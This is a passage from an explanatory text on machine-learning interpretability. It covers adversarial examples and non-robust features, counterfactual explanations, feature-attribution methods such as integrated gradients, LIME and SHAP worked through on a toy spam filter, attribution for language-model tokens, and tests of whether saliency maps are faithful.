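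To test whether these differences came from the data or from the design of the networks, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For digits and ImageNet, the pattern of margins roughly reversed, which suggests that the data caused the differences.

They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these images became insensitive to fine texture, yet its accuracy on ordinary images was only about 3 percentage points lower. The network trained on ordinary images got only 27.45% of the filtered images right. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary images would not have revealed that it depended on fine texture it could largely have done without.

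A large margin along a feature suggests that the network doesn't use it, but this is weaker evidence about the data, because the feature may still predict the label. In another experiment, two features could each separate the classes perfectly, one with a straight boundary and the other with an alternating pattern. When the gap between the classes along the simpler feature was very small, the network hardly used that feature. Once the gap passed a certain size, the network used only that feature.

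### Features that people overlook

If photographs lie very close to the boundary, the nearest boundary point will often look identical to the original. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes often alter features that really do predict the class, rather than just adding meaningless noise.

They call these features non-robust. Suppose alternate pixels were 0.01 brighter in every wolf photograph and 0.01 darker in every husky photograph. A classifier could rely on this texture in ordinary photographs, although nobody would notice it, and changing those pixels by 0.02 would turn one animal's texture into the other's. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, where the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary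 makes the worst small change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

In their main experiment, the researchers slightly changed each training image so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the results looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

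| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, all images of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned the visible objects would have misclassified the test images. Guessing among the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives 10% accuracy, so 43.7% is strong evidence that the tiny changes carried information about the classes in ordinary images.

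A nearest boundary point that looks like noise may therefore show what the classifier relies on. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models use such features, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Calling these features "invisible" to people is a little too strong, however. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the labels computers had given to adversarial images at rates well above chance.

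A more serious complication is that some small changes exploit quirks of a single trained network. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) altered images to fool one network, then showed them to four others trained in the same way from different random starting weights. If the others' outputs barely changed, the alteration probably hadn't affected a feature of the data. Alterations of this kind made up a sizeable share of the successful ones when only very small changes were allowed, while larger alterations mostly affected features the networks shared.

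The nearest boundary point is, by definition, reached by the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, so it may be especially likely to reflect a quirk. A researcher who can retrain the classifier can check whether several copies also change their answer near that point. If the network was trained with random crops, rotations and colour changes, applying them to the image is a test that takes less compute. After these changes, 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label, whereas 86% of images built to fool only one network went back to the original label. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds.

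### Counterfactuals without data behind them

A classifier also labels regions where it had no training examples, and a search can end up in one. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) argue that a counterfactual patient unlike any real case would not help a doctor and might mislead them. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the boundary, which rules out counterfactuals in isolated pockets that contain no training examples.

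They sampled the surroundings of test inputs from four data sets, mostly with random forests as classifiers. Between 29% and 81% of the inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby. They then ran three search methods, including Growing Spheres, on the inputs where the risk was highest. On the small iris flower data set, only 63% of the counterfactuals from two of the methods were justified. For house prices and criminal reoffending, between 84% and 100% were justified, so the methods avoided most of the pockets even for these difficult inputs.

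How much this matters depends on the purpose. The 2017 paper on Growing Spheres explicitly allows absurd counterfactuals, because its aim is to describe the classifier rather than the world. An unjustified pocket is a real part of the classifier's boundary, but it is poor evidence of what the classifier learned from its examples.

The condition is also weaker than it sounds, since a path can connect a real image to a very strange one. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy it. A stricter remedy is to search only among realistic inputs. For tabular data, Vlassopoulos and colleagues bisect between the input and the nearest training examples of the opposite class, and keep the closest boundary crossing. The search stays between real cases, and the computation needed hardly grows with the number of features.

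Moving in a straight line from one photograph's pixels to another's produces images that look like double exposures, so for images the method uses a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs an image from such a list. Searching among these lists instead of the pixels produces changes such as a different expression or a blurrier picture. In a classifier of celebrity photographs, the method showed that blur and open mouths influenced answers they should not have.

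However, such a search can find only images that the generative model can produce. An autoencoder that smooths away fine texture also removes any non-robust features in it, so the classifier may classify the reconstruction differently from the original. Vlassopoulos and colleagues adjusted the autoencoder's training to make this less likely, because explaining a different prediction from the original one would be useless. It also helps to run an unrestricted search alongside the realistic one. If the unrestricted search crosses the boundary after a much smaller change to the pixels, the classifier is sensitive to something that the realistic counterfactual doesn't show.

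## Attributing a decision to input features

A counterfactual shows which change to an input would reverse a decision, but not how much each feature contributed to the score. Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its share in one decision. In the additive pneumonia model, a feature's share was the value of its term. A neural network's score isn't a sum of terms for single features, so there are many ways to divide it among the features, and the methods below divide it differently.

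A very small spam filter makes the differences easy to see. Let x₁ be 1 if a message contains the word "lottery" and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ do the same for "winner". The filter's score is

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The score is 0 if neither word is present and 1 if at least one is, so the two words are redundant cues. The message to explain contains both, which makes it the point (1, 1). Several methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare it with, and here that is the message with neither word, (0, 0). (A message can't contain half a word, but the formula also gives scores for values between 0 and 1, and some methods use them.)

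### The gradient

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed explaining a decision by the gradient of the class probability p at the input x:

attribution to feature i = ∂p/∂xᵢ at x

A positive entry in the gradient means that a slight increase in the feature raises the probability, and the size of the entry is the rate of increase. Other researchers take the gradient of the score instead of the probability. Either method requires one forward pass through the network to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient, however many features there are.

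Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to explain a classifier that distinguished versicolor irises from setosa and virginica by the length and width of their petals and sepals. It got 46 of 50 test flowers right. The classifier labeled each flower using the labels of the four most similar training flowers, so it had no useful gradient. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth classifier that imitated its answers and took the gradient of the imitation. The gradients showed that setosa flowers were classified as not versicolor because their petals were too small, and virginica flowers because theirs were too large. A single weight vector for the whole classifier couldn't have represented both explanations.

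For the spam filter, the gradient is (1 − x₂, 1 − x₁), which at (1, 1) is (0, 0). When one word is present, a slight change in the other has no effect. A gradient can also be close to zero because the score has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a score 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

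A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each entry by the feature's value:

attribution to feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear classifier, a feature's attribution is its weight times its value, so the attributions and the constant add up to the score. The wolf in bright snow, for example, gets 0.45 for its muzzle and 1.6 for the snow. For a nonlinear classifier, the attributions generally don't add up to the score. A feature whose value is 0 also gets an attribution of 0, whatever its effect. In a photograph with no snow, snow would get an attribution of 0 for the answer "husky", although its absence is the main reason for the low score.

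### Occlusion

Occlusion removes a feature completely and measures the change in the score:

attribution to feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value)

Removing only "lottery" from the message leaves "winner", and the score stays at 1. The score also stays at 1 when only "winner" is removed, so occlusion gives both words an attribution of 0. Removing both would lower the score from 1 to 0, but occlusion tests one feature at a time and doesn't measure this joint effect.

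*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tested whether a network responded to the object in a photograph or to its surroundings by moving a grey square across the image and recording the network's output at each position. This method, called occlusion, needs only the classifier's scores. It takes one run for each feature or patch, plus one for the original input.

### Integrated gradients

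A score that is flat at the input must have been steep somewhere on the way from the baseline if the two scores differ. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore averaged the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, integrated gradients, multiplies this average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

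For the spam filter, the line consists of the points (α, α), where the gradient for either word is 1 − α. The gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0, so its average is 0.5, and each word gets an attribution of 0.5.

The two attributions add up to 1, the difference between the scores at the input and at the baseline. This property, called completeness, always holds for the exact integral. Over a tiny step along the line, the score changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's step. Adding up each feature's products along the whole line gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change in the score.

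In practice, a program approximates the integral with a finite sum, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass. Completeness can be used to check the approximation. With 20 steps, the usual formula gives the two words 0.475 each, or 0.95 in total, and with 300 steps the total is 0.997. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

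They also applied the method to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Most attributions were sensible. For example, the network treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer. But it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which is a shortcut. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This led the researchers to find a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining information about atoms and their bonds.

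### LIME

LIME, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the classifier around one input with a linear model that people can read. It first describes the input by features that can be on or off, such as whether each word is present or whether each patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. It then switches off random subsets of them, runs the classifier on every altered version z, and fits a linear model g that minimises

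Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is the list of features that are on, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets less similar to the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A limit on the number of features keeps the explanation short. The weights of g are the attributions.

The spam filter has only four on/off versions, with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best fit is

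g = 0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂

so each word gets 0.5. The fit gives 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, which misses every score by 0.25, because no weighted sum can match all four. For the message itself it gives 1.25 instead of 1, so LIME doesn't guarantee completeness. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits along with its weights.

"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" applies LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. In one explanation, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so the problem did not show up in the accuracy figure.

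With 5,000 altered versions of the input, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network. Its on/off features also limit what it can explain. Showing or greying out patches of an image can't explain why a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", because every patch is sepia.

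### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a classifier, start from the baseline, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

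The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The spam filter's two words can be added in two orders. In each order, the first word added raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in one order, so both get a Shapley value of 0.5. Every order starts at the baseline and ends at the input, so Shapley values also satisfy completeness.

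Shapley values don't always agree with integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the score stays at 0 until both features have changed from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues favour integrated gradients but concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

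An exact calculation needs the score for every subset of features, which for 20 features means more than a million runs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a set of approximations under the name SHAP. The most general, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to on/off versions of the input, as LIME does, but replaces LIME's weights with

π(z′) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

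where k is the number of features that are on and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With ten features, a version that keeps one or nine of them has 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five. LIME, by contrast, gives little weight to a version with only one feature left. The formula is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly at the baseline and at the input. For the spam filter this moves the intercept from 0.25 to 0 and leaves both attributions at 0.5.

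Kernel SHAP converges on the Shapley values for any classifier given enough samples, but some types of model allow faster methods. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. Tree SHAP computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees without going through every subset of features. Deep SHAP passes approximate contributions backwards through the layers of a neural network.

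Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values on the ground that no other additive attribution has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the score, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much in every combination. The proof takes v(S) as given, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers have defined v(S) in several ways, with very different results. They argue that this makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

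### Why the answers differ

The table adds a second filter, x₁x₂, which gives a score of 1 only if both words are present. Sarpong and Commey use this filter to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong.

| Method | Either word suffices: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | Both words needed: x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
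| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| LIME, unweighted | 0.5 and 0.5, intercept 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.5, intercept −0.25 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient and occlusion measure how the filter's output responds to changes in the current message. In the filter where either word suffices, changing one word alone makes no difference, so 0 is correct. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the difference in output between the message and the baseline among the words. That difference is 1 and the two words play identical roles, so each gets half. LIME's weights give the best additive approximation of the filter's output across all four versions of the message.

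An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. A word with an occlusion score of 0 can still affect the filter's output, and removing a word with a Shapley value of 0.5 won't necessarily lower the score by 0.5. The Shapley values are the same in both columns, but the two filters have different occlusion scores, so it can help to run more than one method.

Another method finds the smallest sets of features that are each enough to produce the answer on their own. The first filter has two such sets, "lottery" alone and "winner" alone, while the second has only one, which contains both words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats these minimal sufficient subsets and Shapley values as equally valid explanations of a decision, and criticises the assumption that a decision has only one true feature-based explanation.

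### Choices that change the answer

The result also depends on settings within each method, such as the baseline, which can even reverse an attribution's sign. For a linear classifier, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The husky on gravel in the earlier table has features (0.3, 0.3). With a baseline of (0, 0), the attribution for snow is +0.6, which pushes towards "wolf". With the average of the six photographs, (0.6, 0.5), as the baseline, it is −0.4, which pushes towards "husky". Both are correct, because the photograph has more snow than the first baseline and less than the second.

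For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline, because it contains no objects and usually has a score near zero. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. Their objection is reasonable, because integrated gradients assign 0 to every pixel that is the same in the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a husky's coat get an attribution of 0 even if the classifier relies on them.

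Most classifiers can't run with a feature missing, so a researcher who removes one has to put another value in its place. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, which defines each method by how it fills in removed features, which output it studies, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The replacement values can be drawn from the data regardless of the other features, or limited to values that fit the features still present.

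Suppose a classifier's score is x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. The average score is 0.5, so at (1, 1) there is 0.5 to divide between the features. If missing values are filled in without regard to the known feature, x₁ gets all of it. If they must be consistent with it, knowing that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is 1 too. Whichever feature is added first then raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, and averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25, even though the classifier doesn't use x₂.

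Sundararajan and Najmi warn about this kind of counterintuitive result, which resembles the mistake of reading Haufe's patterns as a list of what a classifier uses. Ignoring the correlations when filling in values is therefore a better way to find out what a classifier relies on. The drawback is that the classifier has to score combinations such as (1, 0) that never occur in the data, where training has done little to shape its outputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using filled-in values that respect the correlations, but Kernel SHAP usually approximates this by assuming that features are independent.

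LIME's attributions also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. If each word removed from the message divides a version's weight by ten, the attributions in the redundant-cue example fall from 0.5 to 0.09, because the three versions that score 1 then have almost all the weight in the fit, and removing a word makes no difference among them. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the attributions approach 0, the value that occlusion gives.

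Grouping features can have the opposite effect. If a researcher treats the two words as one feature, occlusion gives the pair an attribution of 1. Pixels need grouping too, because neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) notes that a single pixel has a negligible effect on the score. The researchers instead masked rings five pixels wide around the centre of each galaxy image, which suited the ring-like shapes they were looking for. For ordinary photographs, *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares square masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

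### Attribution to tokens

In a language model, the features are usually the tokens of the prompt. A gradient method produces one number for each entry of a token's vector. Adding these numbers gives the token's attribution, and adding the attributions of "un", "h" and "appiness" gives the attribution of "unhappiness". For integrated gradients, these totals still satisfy completeness.

The researcher also has to decide which score to explain. If the answer is "yes" or "no", the difference between the scores of those two tokens is a good choice, because an instruction such as "answer yes or no" may raise both scores and the difference cancels the shared increase. For longer answers, one can hold the response fixed and attribute its log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) does this to compare attribution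 methods on six language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) define gradient-based attributions for a single token's score, for the whole distribution over next tokens and for the model's uncertainty. These attributions can differ because a token can make the model more certain in general without being the reason for one particular answer.

Tokens are harder to remove than pixels. Deleting one shifts all the later ones and may leave an ungrammatical sentence, while a replacement word adds its own meaning. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of all-zero word vectors, which doesn't correspond to any actual text. They justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, but they observed this in the text networks of 2017, and it may not hold for current language models.

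#### Interactions and long contexts

The meaning of a sentence depends on how its words combine, which a list with one number per token can't show. In "not good", much of the effect belongs to the pair. A simple measure of the interaction between two features is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

This gives −1 for the filter where either word suffices and +1 for the filter that needs both, so it separates two cases that have the same Shapley values. But a prompt of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million pairs, and far more combinations of three or more tokens.

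*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) accounts for interactions using second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with another. With prompts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples. Splitting the text into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds, but a measure of how much the top-ranked tokens matter to the output fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The drop could be larger when the answer depends on two passages too far apart to fit in one window.

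Long prompts also tend to repeat information. If a contract names the tenant in three places, a model asked for the name can copy it from any of them. Removing one mention may then barely change the probability of the right answer, so occlusion would give all three mentions a value near 0, as it did with the two words in the spam filter.

When a model writes a long answer, its earlier output becomes part of its input, so some of the prompt's influence passes through that output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this by attributing every generated token to all the tokens before it, then averages the attributions between each pair of sentences to make the resulting table readable. But if one token in a 30-token sentence has an attribution of 0.9 and the others have 0, averaging gives the sentence only 0.03. Summing would avoid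 this but would favour long sentences.

#### Cost and recent methods

For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients take 20 to 300 of each if the usual number of steps is enough. Occlusion takes 2,049 runs. Shapley values need about as many runs for each token order sampled, and a reasonable average needs many orders. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this amount of computation as a limit on using SHAP for long texts. Grouping the prompt's tokens into 50 sentences would reduce occlusion to 51 runs, but would not show which words in a sentence mattered.

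Several newer methods are meant to improve on a plain gradient without requiring thousands of runs. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. AttnLRP adapts the rules to the attention parts of language models. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) lists AttnLRP among the most advanced methods for language models, along with Progressive Inference and JoPA, and uses it to study which parts of long prompts affect the output.

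A model's attention weights are available from every run without extra computation, but they are a poor substitute for feature attribution. They show where an attention head draws information from, but not what later layers do with it. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which quite different attention patterns led to nearly the same predictions.

It isn't clear which method is best for language models. Liu and colleagues report that their attributions did better than established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and data set, when judged by the effect of removing tokens. *PLEX* (2025), however, warns that gradients can become uninformative in deep networks and cites a study of misogyny detection that favoured SHAP and another perturbation method. SHAP and LIME predate today's language models, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded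 theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. Sarpong and Commey describe attribution for large language models as largely an open problem.

### Choosing a method

The choice of attribution method depends mainly on the question being asked and how much access there is to the model. *ABLE* (2026) divides the common methods into white-box methods, which use the model's internals, and black-box methods, which only query it.

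| Question | Method | Access needed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a slight change to this input do to the score? | Gradient | Gradients | One forward, one backward |
| What does each feature add, if the score is roughly linear? | Gradient times input | Gradients | One forward, one backward |
| What would happen if this word or patch were missing? | Occlusion | Scores | One per group, plus one |
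| How does the difference from a baseline divide along a straight line? | Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
| How does it divide on average over all orders of adding features? | Shapley values (SHAP) | Scores | About one per feature for each order sampled |
| Which short weighted sum best imitates the classifier near this input? | LIME | Scores | Often thousands |

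Someone looking for shortcuts in an open-weight model could start with integrated gradients, which need only modest compute and don't give a cue a score of zero just because other cues could replace it. Occluding the highest-ranked words, first separately and then together, would show whether the model needs all of them or just one.

Many commercial language models don't give users gradients, and some return only text. When only text is available, a user can run each version of the prompt many times and count how often the answer appears. For a prompt of 50 sentences, occlusion with 100 runs per version takes 5,100 runs, because it tests the full prompt and 50 versions with one sentence removed. After 100 runs, a frequency near one half has a standard error of about 0.05, so small attributions would be hard to distinguish from noise.

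Attributions from any method are hard to interpret without the settings used to compute them. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for published attributions includes the score being explained, how features are grouped, the baseline, how absent features are filled in, and the number of samples. Without the baseline for the husky on gravel, a reader couldn't tell whether the snow's attribution should be +0.6 or −0.4.

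## Testing an explanation and what it says about the whole model

A reader who has all the settings can recompute an attribution but can't tell by looking at it whether it describes the classifier. A doctor may recognise a cancer by the tissue while a network recognises it by a watermark on the X-ray. A heatmap (an image of the attributions, also called a saliency map) that highlights the tissue would then look right to the doctor but misdescribe the network. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, note that agreement with human judgement makes an explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful to the model.

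Nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary network and photograph, so researchers test attribution methods in artificial situations where they know at least part of the right answer.

### Randomising the weights

If a heatmap describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

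Plain gradients changed along with the weights, and so did GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers had scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps, also changed little. The maps from these two guided methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in an image and needs no training.

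For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a bird in one photograph remained recognisable on the map long after that. Both methods multiply the gradient by the input or by its difference from a baseline. In an image of a handwritten digit on a background of zeros, the background therefore gets an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are, and the shape of the digit remains visible on the map.

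Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, but several methods still produced maps on which the digit stood out. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found the same with tabular data in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart.

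A method that fails these tests can't show what a network has learned. A method can also pass and still be wrong, since its map can change with the weights yet highlight the wrong pixels. Whether a method passes also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided BackProp passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Researchers still rely on the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier built from attention layers, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't establish that.

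### Removing features and retraining

Another way to check an attribution is to remove the highest-ranked pixels and see how far accuracy falls. The trouble is that the network has never seen images with pixels missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They replaced 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, chosen at random, with the average colour:

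| Network | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original images | Original | 76.68% |
| Trained on original images | 90% of pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| Trained on images with 90% replaced | 90% of pixels replaced | 63.53% |

More than four fifths of the fall in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five networks from scratch. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further.

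By this measure, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp did no better than an edge detector or a random choice of pixels, and mostly did worse than the random choice. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of several noisy copies of an image, did not improve the results. Two similar methods did far better than random. One squares the attributions before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

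ROAR trains a new network, which may use different features from the original, so gradients can score worse than chance on ROAR without being worse than chance at finding what the original network uses. Suppose a spam filter relies only on "lottery", although "winner" would predict spam equally well. An attribution that gives everything to "lottery" is correct. But after "lottery" is removed, a new filter can learn "winner" and reach the same accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Hooker and colleagues remove pixels in several stages partly for this reason, since accuracy must drop once every redundant feature is gone.

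*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, the gap still has the shape of a bird. Random holes have no such shape, which may be one reason random removal did so well.

ROAR is still commonly used to compare attribution methods. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists studies from 2019 to 2025 that used it this way, and reports that ROAR scores are persistently biased in favour of blurry maps. A good ROAR score is therefore weak evidence on its own, especially for a method that smooths its maps.

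### Planting a known cue

Zhou and colleagues made sure they knew what their networks relied on. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and gave each photograph a random label, so that nothing about the bird predicted it. They then altered only the photographs with a positive label, using one of five changes that could occur unnoticed in a real data set: blur, brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. A network that ignored the alteration would average 50% accuracy. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95%, so those 70 must have relied almost entirely on the planted cue.

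The random labels are essential. An earlier study used images of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label, and assumed that a correct attribution should fall on the background alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images did well when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animals.

Nearly all of the attribution should then fall on the area that the alteration can affect. None of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. If a network outputs "negative" because a corner is empty, the map should highlight the empty corner, and one that highlights the bird instead is misleading.

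The researchers ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labelled the reviews at random, changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, and trained a network that classified over 97% of them correctly. Its attention weights gave the articles 8.6% of the total, although articles made up 7.9% of the words. So the attention weights hardly registered the only words that mattered. (The network was a small recurrent one, far simpler than a current language model.)

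Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned method before any real analysis by training a model that is certain to use a known cue and checking that the method finds it. The cue should be of the kind one is worried about, since a method that finds watermarks may still miss a change in hue. The test requires at least one extra training run, which takes a modest amount of compute for an image classifier and much less for a probe.

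### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The tester in a dry run knows where to look, but an engineer inspecting a new model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

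To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes. The network's spurious score is the share of these images that it then assigned to the cue's class. They counted networks with a score above 0.85 as relying on the shortcut and those with a score below 0.1 as normal.

When the researchers knew about the tag and explained images that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, maps from three of the four methods had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.67 with a map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Guided BackProp reached 0.81, even though it had failed the randomisation tests of 2018. But the maps also highlighted the tag for normal networks, with similarities between 0.41 and 0.81 across the three data sets, so a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the network uses it. None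 of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where the maps have no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning in this case. Their figures are less clear-cut, because for three of the methods the maps of the shortcut and normal networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But the engineer has just one of the two networks and wouldn't know what to compare its maps with.

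The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Participants not told of possible shortcuts | Participants told of them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
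| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

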